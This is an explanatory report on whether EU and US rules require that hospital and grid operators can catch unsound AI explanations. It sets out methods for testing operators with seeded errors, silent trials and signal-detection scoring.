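European and American law both expect developers to give operators enough information to judge an AI system's advice. Neither expressly requires anyone to show that operators can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one. A hospital can therefore comply with the rules and still not know whether its staff would notice a misleading heat map.

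### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest product rules on systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The company behind the physician's X-ray software is a provider, and the hospital is a deployer.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, systems listed in Annex III of the Act must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Annex III includes safety components in the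 electricity supply and systems that triage emergency patients.

Some products will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. (The Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.) A private hospital could therefore buy a chest X-ray tool in 2029 that never had to comply. The rule might discourage a provider from replacing a poor heat-map method if the replacement counted as a significant change.

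Five articles matter most to operators and explanations:

| Article | Who must provide what | Who must be competent | Must anyone show that operators can catch a bad explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers: support for their staff's AI literacy | Staff, but to no guaranteed level | No |
| 13 | Provider: instructions on purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, explanation features | Nobody named | No |
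| 14 | Provider: a system that people can effectively oversee | Overseers, whom the system must "enable" to understand, interpret and override it | Not expressly |
| 26 | Deployer: people to oversee the system, monitoring and logs | Overseers, who need competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly |
| 86 | Deployer: an explanation for a person affected by a decision | Nobody named | No |

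### What providers must supply

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy in testing and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces heat maps must describe them, but the article does not clearly oblige providers to offer explanations.

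Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticise the Act for setting no precise threshold for explainability. They fear that companies will treat explanation as "box-ticking" and buy methods that satisfy lawyers without making anyone safer. They contrast the Act with a 1974 American credit law that requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. They read the law as ruling out any black box whose main factors the lender cannot isolate. They also point out that such a clear rule is workable only because it covers a narrow activity. Writing one for every kind of diagnosis and grid emergency would be much harder.

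Article 13 may still give a hospital some protection against unfaithful explanations, because it requires the instructions to be correct. If a manual says the coloured area of a heat map shows why the model suspected pneumonia, and the map looks the same after someone scrambles the model's weights, the manual is wrong. But the article doesn't require the provider to run that test, and a provider could word the manual more carefully by calling the map a visual aid.

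### What oversight means

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring that operators be able to validate explanations. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

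Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since planted errors still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers, and so does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but has no control over how much time a physician has for each patient.

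The article can be read more strictly. It begins by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and oversight that misses most of the system's errors is hardly effective. On this reading, a provider would need evidence from tests with real users. But the wording equally allows a provider to argue that it supplied a good interface and that the hospital's staff were responsible for the rest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats how to test compliance as an open question.

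The Act is much more specific about AI systems that identify people remotely by their face or another physical feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU legislators did not require a similar check for medical or grid decisions.

### Competence on paper

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. If an authority interprets "necessary" strictly, a physician who cannot detect the system's errors arguably lacks the competence to oversee it.

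In practice, organisations may offer much weaker evidence. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for overseeing the system, but not whether that person has ever caught one of its mistakes.

The 2026 amendments also weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems and already applies. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but need not "guarantee any specific level" for any individual. Legislators relaxed the duty because they considered it a burden, particularly on small companies. The change probably does little harm to safety, since there is no good evidence that general AI courses help people catch bad explanations. A hospital also could not use the change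 to excuse incompetent oversight of a high-risk system, because Article 26 will apply separately.

Providers of medical software may get further relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own EU legislation protects people equally well. Medical devices are eligible, so Articles 13 and 14 could apply to diagnostic software in a reduced form, although the amendments forbid any reduction in overall protection. Article 26 is not among the articles that can be limited, so hospitals will still have to choose competent people, even if providers have to give those people less information.

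### A right to an explanation that few patients will have

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right belongs to the person affected, not the operator. It covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because a dispatcher followed an AI recommendation therefore cannot use Article 86 to find out why.

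Most patients cannot use it either, because diagnostic software is normally high-risk as a medical device, not because it appears in Annex III. Someone given low priority by an emergency triage system might have a claim, but the patient with suspected pneumonia would not.

Even if a claim succeeded, the deployer would have to explain only the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, which does not require a faithful explanation of the model. A hospital could truthfully reply, without knowing what the model computed, that the software gave the patient low priority, a nurse confirmed this after checking the patient's pulse and breathing, and the patient waited. That might be more useful to the patient than a list of SHAP scores.

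It is also unclear when the right begins. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk, and so none needs explaining, until December 2027. AlgoSoc also notes that Article 86 applies only where a person has no right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law. That law's main provisions on explanations concern decisions made solely by automated means, so they too will often not cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with AI help.

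### When grid software counts as high-risk

Articles 13, 14 and 26 will protect a dispatcher only if the software is a safety component. The amended definition covers software intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and software whose failure would endanger them. It excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, performance or user assistance, unless the software's failure would endanger health and safety.

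This distinction may be hard to draw for tools such as TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent overloads. Preventing an overload can protect equipment and people, but it is also part of running a grid cheaply. Under the amendments, the provider determines the tool's intended purpose, so the provider's description of it could matter a great deal.

A provider might also argue that an advisory tool endangers nobody when it fails, because a dispatcher checks every strategy before acting. If regulators accepted this, the rules on human oversight would not apply to the tool, on the assumption that human oversight works. TenneT's evaluation could not support that assumption because it included no bad strategies. A dispatcher's load-flow calculation would support it better, at least for advice that a simulation can test.

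The Act mostly does not apply directly to air traffic control. Aviation has its own EU legislation, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include transparency and human oversight but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Aviation licensing will continue to govern the competence of controllers.

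### Independent review in American law

In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, whether software is a medical device depends partly on whether a professional can review its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists four conditions for an exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms and published studies. It must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on the software. The physician's X-ray tool fails the first condition, so no explanation could exempt it.

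The FDA reissued its guidance on the last condition on 29 January 2026. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends that developers state the software's purpose and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag anything missing or unexpected. Such guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

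Most of this information is about the system as a whole. That is sensible, because a doctor can judge whether the study population resembles their own patients. However, the agency also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and a post-hoc explanation might be used for that.

In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence. But the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, say whether the development and validation data were independent, or reveal which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA concludes that the doctor cannot independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so the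 software is a device.

Software that counts as a device can still be sold, but the FDA oversees it and may require the developer to show that it is safe and effective. In effect, American law relies on the doctor's judgement when the doctor can review the software's advice, and on the regulator otherwise. This is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues want, except that AI devices have often reached the market without a clinical trial.

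A developer could try to fix the mammogram software by disclosing the inputs and the data and adding a SHAP list of the most influential variables. The guidance doesn't recommend testing whether such a list is faithful. It also doesn't generally require evidence that doctors would use the information to catch mistakes, stating only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. The legal standard itself depends on what the software is intended to enable, and a developer can intend a review that busy doctors never carry out.

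### Urgent decisions and lists of options

The FDA recognises that people need time to review advice. It says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review condition, and it lists sepsis and stroke alarms as devices. Faruq and Deoras give two examples that differ only in timing. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would actively oversee the same software as a device if the prediction were for an event in the next 24 hours.

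The FDA has still not defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out. This leaves developers uncertain about decisions that take an hour or an afternoon. The Pakistani trial showed that a doctor may miss flawed advice even with enough time.

The FDA's preference for lists is harder to defend. The agency treats software that offers several options, even in order of priority, as supporting a doctor's judgement, and software that gives one specific answer as directing it. The 2026 guidance relaxes this when only one option is clinically appropriate. But in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone. That result comes from a handful of cases and should not decide policy, but it suggests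 that the agency should ask for evidence before assuming that a list keeps doctors independent.

The US health department's HTI-1 rule, issued in December 2023, requires developers of certified electronic health record systems to show users standard facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, development data and tested performance. These facts could help a hospital notice that a sepsis model was tested on unsuitable patients, but they do not explain individual predictions. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so the law may stop guaranteeing hospitals this information.

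### Guidance for aviation, industrial control and nuclear plants

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has addressed explanations in more detail than any other infrastructure regulator. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for pilots and controllers during live work. It recommends that operators receive understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right moment. The developer should also ensure that the explanation is valid, which goes further towards faithfulness than Article 13 or the FDA's guidance. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval. Even a valid explanation could mislead a controller who misreads it.

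In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to understand AI's particular risks, train their staff and keep people responsible for important decisions. The principles are voluntary and set no standard for how well those people must detect errors.

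Grid and nuclear regulators have mostly relied on rules that predate these tools. The mandatory standards of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, require control-room operators to be certified and trained. Certification shows that operators can run the grid and have the skill to test a switching action, but not that they can judge an AI's explanation. In 2024, nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint paper on AI. It discusses human factors and safety engineering issues that developers and plants should consider, but creates no new requirements.

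### What a malpractice suit could do to checking

Doctors may have a legal reason not to check the AI at all. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports on research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. According to *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the researchers tested legal scenarios on mock juries, and the public tends to assume that AI is never wrong.

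Mock juries are an imperfect guide to real cases because many malpractice claims settle before trial, and in court, expert witnesses testify about what a competent doctor would have done. Overruling software is not negligent in itself. But doctors and hospital lawyers may respond to the perceived danger whether or not real juries would behave like mock ones.

The effect on a doctor's decision can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose the doctor and the AI disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the doctor thinks the AI is wrong with probability r. Both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and equally likely to lead to a suit. A doctor who wrongly overrides the AI loses the suit with probability o, and one who wrongly follows it loses with probability f. Overriding is then legally safer only if

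(1 − r) × o < r × f, which means r > o ÷ (o + f)

If juries treat both mistakes alike, the doctor is legally safer overriding the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right, which is also best for the patient. Suppose instead that the doctor's chance of losing a suit is 70% after wrongly overriding the AI (o) and 50% after wrongly following it (f), both invented figures. Overriding is then legally safer only when the doctor is at least about 58% sure that the AI is wrong. At 55%, overriding would still be better for the patient, but the doctor's risk of losing a suit would be 31.5% for overriding and 27.5% for following.

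A check is worth a doctor's time only if it could change the decision, and this higher threshold means that fewer checks will, especially those that yield only weak clues. In the earlier invented example of a chest X-ray tool, an odd heat map raised the chance of an error only from 5% to about 14%. That alone would not justify an override, even before a fair jury, but it could justify examining the patient again. A doctor who expects to follow the AI anyway has less reason to repeat the examination.

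Fear of lawsuits could also undermine a sensible safeguard. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. If the hospital keeps both diagnoses, it will have a record of every disagreement, which a patient's lawyer could use against a doctor who kept to their own view. The lawyer might also show jurors a heat map that the doctor dismissed, whether it highlighted a tumour or the collarbones, and the jurors would be no better able than the doctor to tell whether it was faithful.

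In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Such a law could make the problem worse if it protected only doctors who followed the AI. In the model, lowering f from 50% to 20% while o stays at 70% would raise the threshold for overriding from 58% to 78%. A law that protected any doctor who had reviewed the case carefully, whether or not they followed the AI, would not have this effect.

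The association also wants developers and healthcare organisations to share responsibility with physicians. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes its proposal to assign each group distinct duties, which fits the fact that each can check different things. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have had a similar effect. As Chung and colleagues describe it, the directive would in some cases have presumed that a faulty system caused the harm, leaving the company to prove otherwise. They expected this to push companies towards explainable systems, even ones that were no more accurate or safe, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

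## How can an organisation test whether its operators can validate explanations?

A hospital or grid company can plant bad advice and bad explanations among ordinary cases and count how many its operators catch. The law requires competent operators but does not clearly require this kind of test, so organisations have to design their own. Before they test anyone, they need to find out how often the system is wrong on local cases and decide who should make each check.

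### Giving each check to someone who can make it

Testing physicians on whether a heat map is faithful to the model would be pointless, because only someone who can rerun the model, such as the developer, a hospital data scientist or an outside laboratory, can check that. In a control room, the dispatcher can check a switching action with a load-flow calculation, an engineer can keep a record of the forecasts, and the developer is responsible for the list of influential inputs.

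The organisation can then test each person with the kind of error they are supposed to catch. It would show physicians wrong diagnoses and medically unsound reasons. It would give data scientists a set of heat maps, one of them drawn from a network with scrambled weights, and ask them to find that map by running tests. Data scientists need testing too, since many in the study by Kaur and colleagues misread SHAP charts.

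According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If nobody on staff can make one of the checks needed to validate an explanation, the organisation has to buy that check from outside or stop treating the explanation as a safeguard, because training physicians harder will not give them the ability to make it.

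### Running the system without acting on it

Before operators start using the system, a hospital can run it silently. The software reads each new X-ray and stores its rating and heat map, but staff treat the patient without seeing either. The hospital later compares the ratings with the best available answer, such as a CT scan or the final diagnosis. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to differences between the patients used to evaluate a model and those it later serves. A silent run is meant to detect those differences.

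Hiding the output prevents the software from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. But a model can still score well by relying on decisions doctors have already made, as Epic's sepsis model could, so the hospital should also record whether each warning came before the staff had acted. At grid companies, nobody carries out the recommendations of a silent tool, so engineers have to simulate what each action would have done, using the actual wind and demand.

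If the software is wrong on 10 of the first 500 X-rays, its error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 3.6%. That is precise enough to expose a product far worse than advertised, but ten errors are too few to show which kinds of patients it tends to misread. They are still worth keeping for testing operators, because they are real mistakes on local patients, with the explanations the system produced.

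### Building the test cases

A fair test needs all four combinations of good and bad advice with good and bad explanations:

| | Medically sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Accept | Accept the advice and report the explanation |
| Wrong advice | Reject, although the explanation is convincing | Reject |

If the test pairs right advice only with sound explanations and wrong advice only with unsound ones, operators can pass by judging how sensible the explanation looks. They would still be unprepared for the most harmful combination in *Fool Me Once?*, a wrong diagnosis with a fairly accurate written rationale.

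When the silent run yields too few errors, the organisation has to create some. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for this, developed on an organic-chemistry case. The procedure is to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy and introduce one known error into another copy. Its authors caution that it would need to be validated with clinical cases and clinicians before being used for patient care.

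The same procedure compares a neutral instruction with an explicit request to audit the material. A hospital could ask half its physicians to make a diagnosis and the other half to look for mistakes. If the second half caught far more, that would suggest the physicians can find errors but don't habitually look for them. If both halves did badly, reminders to be careful would not help.

Operators should also be unable to tell which errors were seeded. Nguyen and colleagues made the confidence figures in their drone-security experiment uninformative, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation. But a hospital testing how its staff will perform with a particular product should leave the confidence figures unchanged, since a low figure may be the most useful warning on the screen.

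A test should require operators to say what is wrong, because vague suspicion may not be enough to correct the problem. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how clinical AI systems respond to feedback after an error. The systems fixed 24.8% of their errors when told only to reject the decision and reconsider, and 73.6% when the feedback stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Even with the more detailed feedback, a new potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30.2% of the corrections. A test of an LLM tool should therefore continue after the operator catches the first mistake, to check whether they notice the next one.

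### Scoring the answers

In a hypothetical example, three physicians each review 100 X-rays for pneumonia with software that is right on 80 of them. The physicians record their own answers before they see the software's advice. Each is right on 73 X-rays at first and on 80 after seeing the advice.

| | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before advice | 73 | 73 | 73 |
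| Right answers after advice | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Accepted right advice | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Accepted wrong advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| d′ | 0.80 | 1.68 | Not defined |
| Relative AI reliance | 20 of 24 (83%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 17 (24%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 0 of 17 (0%) |

All three have the same average accuracy, although B rejects most of the software's errors and C rejects none. Average accuracy is nevertheless the most widely used measure in this field, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The review adds that counting how often people agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, does not show whether they were right to do so either.

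The index d′ (pronounced "d prime") comes from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Here it combines the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or sceptical they are. The formula gives no value for physician C, because z has no finite value at 100%, but a physician who accepts everything is not distinguishing right advice from wrong.

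In practice, d′ can be very low. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of people working with AI advice, including dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer and doctors examining colonoscopies. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to correct advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, half that of physician A.

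The last two rows of the table cover only the X-rays on which physician and software disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the definitions:

relative AI reliance = (switches to right advice) ÷ (cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (right answers kept) ÷ (cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Ideally both rates would be 100%. Unlike d′, they show which way a person errs. A gives up too many right answers, and B ignores too much good advice. But the operator has to give a first answer, and the rates rest on few cases, such as the 17 X-rays behind B's 94%.

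Average accuracy is even more misleading in ordinary work, where the software makes errors less often than in a test. If it were wrong on 2% of X-rays and the physicians accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, A would be right 93.5% of the time, B 80% and C 98%. C would have the highest accuracy despite catching none of the software's errors.

Explanations can also hide the problem by improving overall results without helping people reject wrong advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

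### Why errors have to be seeded

If an operator catches 7 of 10 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is roughly 40% to 89%. They might miss more than half of all errors or only one in nine, so a ten-error test cannot distinguish a weak operator from a good one.

Showing that somebody rarely misses an error takes far more cases. If an operator misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching n errors in a row is

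(1 − m)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate m is below 5%, the test must include enough errors, n, that somebody with a 5% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. That chance is 5.1% with 58 errors and 4.8% with 59, so the operator has to catch 59 out of 59.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if none missed | Errors needed if one missed | Ordinary cases needed to meet that many errors with none missed, at a 2% error rate |
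|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 700 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |

A physician who reads 40 X-rays a shift would need about 74 shifts to read 2,950. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for every X-ray to find the 59 that the software got wrong. The software might have changed by then. With seeded errors, the hospital knows the answers in advance and can finish the test in days.

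Pooling several operators' results helps to a limited extent. TenneT's GridOptions had eight users when it was evaluated. If each user saw a different set of eight seeded errors and the group caught all 64, TenneT could conclude that the group's average miss rate was below 5%. But the average could hide one weak dispatcher. And if all eight users saw the same eight errors, TenneT would learn little about whether they catch other kinds of error, even though it would still have 64 answers.

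### Airport screeners, insulin doses and licence examinations

Airports already seed errors on a large scale. Their X-ray systems insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener presses the alarm button. The screener learns at once if the threat was false, and must then inspect the bag again without the inserted picture. In the European Union, screeners whose scores are too low must get extra training.

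In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these false threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The false threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. The study measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

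Changing the length of a test by a factor of k changes its reliability r according to a standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Cutting the test from 100 images to 10 reduces its reliability from 0.7 to 0.19. If seeded AI errors behave like false threats, about four-fifths of the variation in scores on a ten-error test would be due to chance, which is too much for a hospital to rely on the scores when deciding who may use a system.

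The study also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more false threats also caught more real items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. But screeners found the false threats more often than the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

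Seeded errors can also make people better at the task. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried to counter this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the students' detection rate on the ordinary displays without significantly more false alarms. When the students had two kinds of target to find, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A hospital that seeded only false pneumonia ratings might therefore make its physicians more alert to those without helping them notice a missed collapsed lung.

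In medicine, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with deliberately bad explanations. The study had eight clinicians choose insulin doses for hospital patients and compared these with doses chosen by three specialists. In the main part of the study, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation listing the factors behind it. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

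For another ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations, so that a blood-glucose reading might carry an unrelated item's score. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The clinicians still saw the AI's dose, and nobody told them the explanations were false. The benefit of AI help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among junior doctors.

This is evidence that nonsense explanations do harm, but it does not show how many clinicians noticed them. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who spotted a false explanation could reasonably have become less confident in a sound dose, and might then have scored worse than one who noticed nothing. A button for reporting faulty explanations would have distinguished doctors who noticed from those who did not. The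 result is also preliminary, because the study had only eight clinicians and ten cases.

Other industries license operators partly by making them deal with planted failures. To keep flying, airline pilots must regularly handle engine failures and other emergencies in a simulator. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators take a written examination and an operating test that includes simulator scenarios, and they repeat the operating test every year. The scenarios include failed instruments, so candidates must recognise a false reading, which is close to what an operator must do with a bad AI output. American grid operators earn their certificate through a multiple-choice examination and keep it through continuing education, which includes simulations but no simulator examination. Nuclear examiners could add a wrong AI recommendation to an existing scenario fairly easily, while the grid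 industry would first have to create a practical examination.

### Setting a pass mark and testing again

An operator who rejects all advice will catch every error planted in the test, so the pass mark has to cover rejecting correct advice as well as accepting wrong advice. This requires plenty of cases in which the advice is correct. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test for airport screeners that used 128 images of bags, half of them containing a prohibited item, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as misses.

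How strict the pass mark should be depends on how much harm a missed error would do and whether anything else would catch it. A very strict mark can fail capable operators. If a hospital required operators to catch all 59 errors in a test of 59, someone who misses only 2% of errors would have about a 30% chance of passing. Few operators would come near that standard. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

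A more realistic rule might require each operator to catch 14 out of 14 errors, or 21 out of 22, and to accept at least 90% of correct advice. Passing would rule out a miss rate above 20%. The hospital could pool results across the department to get a more precise estimate. It should also set the rule before anyone takes the test, because managers who have already paid for a system will be tempted to lower the pass mark.

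Operators who pass the test may still behave differently at work if they are penalised for overriding the AI. A physician whose manager counts overrides as delays may catch every error planted in the test but still approve everything on a busy night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training include cases known to be wrong and that overriding the AI not harm an operator's career.

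When the developer updates the model, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If their outputs differ on 30 of 2,000 X-rays, clinicians need to examine only those 30 to see what has changed. The hospital should add any new kinds of error to the next operator test. An update that changes only the explanation method needs a new faithfulness test, even though the system's accuracy stays the same.

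The seeded cases need updating too. At the European airport, the average detection rate rose over the four years, and the scores became less useful for telling screeners apart. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

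### Who has the staff to do this

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it on their own data. These figures come from a 2024 survey published by ONC, the US health department's office for health information technology. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
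|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| More than 400 beds | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. But about half of hospitals did not respond to the survey, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested its accuracy. The survey covered accuracy, bias and monitoring, but not whether anyone had tested the explanations or the staff who read them, so the 71% may include many hospitals that have done neither.

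By 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier, and 55% used AI to help interpret medical images (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). After adjusting for other differences, the study found that critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI but no less likely to use generative AI. Some of the hospitals with the least capacity for testing are therefore acquiring tools that can write persuasive rationales.

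Money is part of the reason. In a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, summarised by Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, against 6.8% at large health systems. Four in five respondents said it was difficult to verify vendors' claims without formal governance. Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test on. At ten X-rays a day, a hospital would need nearly ten months to collect 2,950. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that problems with the volume and quality of rural data make evaluations of predictive models less robust.

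There seem to be no comparable national figures for utilities. Most grid tools with published evaluations belong to large transmission companies, which have their own engineers and simulators. A town's electricity company with a handful of dispatchers may not have the staff to run a silent trial or enough operators to pool their results.

Small organisations could share some of the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that oversight staff can work across several organisations, and a group of rural hospitals could jointly pay for faithfulness tests and a bank of seeded cases. Each hospital would still need accuracy results from its own patients or, if it has too few, from those of a similar hospital.

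Accreditation might also push hospitals towards testing. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 that recommends local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that meet standards for AI governance, monitoring and staff education (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The certificate would be more informative if hospitals also had to report how many seeded errors their staff caught.

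### Cost, deception and realism

Testing takes clinicians away from patients. A test with 14 seeded errors and 42 sound cases, at two minutes each, lasts nearly two hours, so a department of 40 physicians would spend about 75 hours on it, plus preparation time. A test with 59 errors and the same proportion of sound cases would take each physician about eight hours. That is too much for a scheduling tool but may be reasonable for software that influences who gets emergency surgery. Spreading the seeded cases through ordinary work, as airports do, makes the test less disruptive but slower. An organisation that finds even the short test too long can still use the system, but should not tell patients or regulators that its staff will catch the errors.

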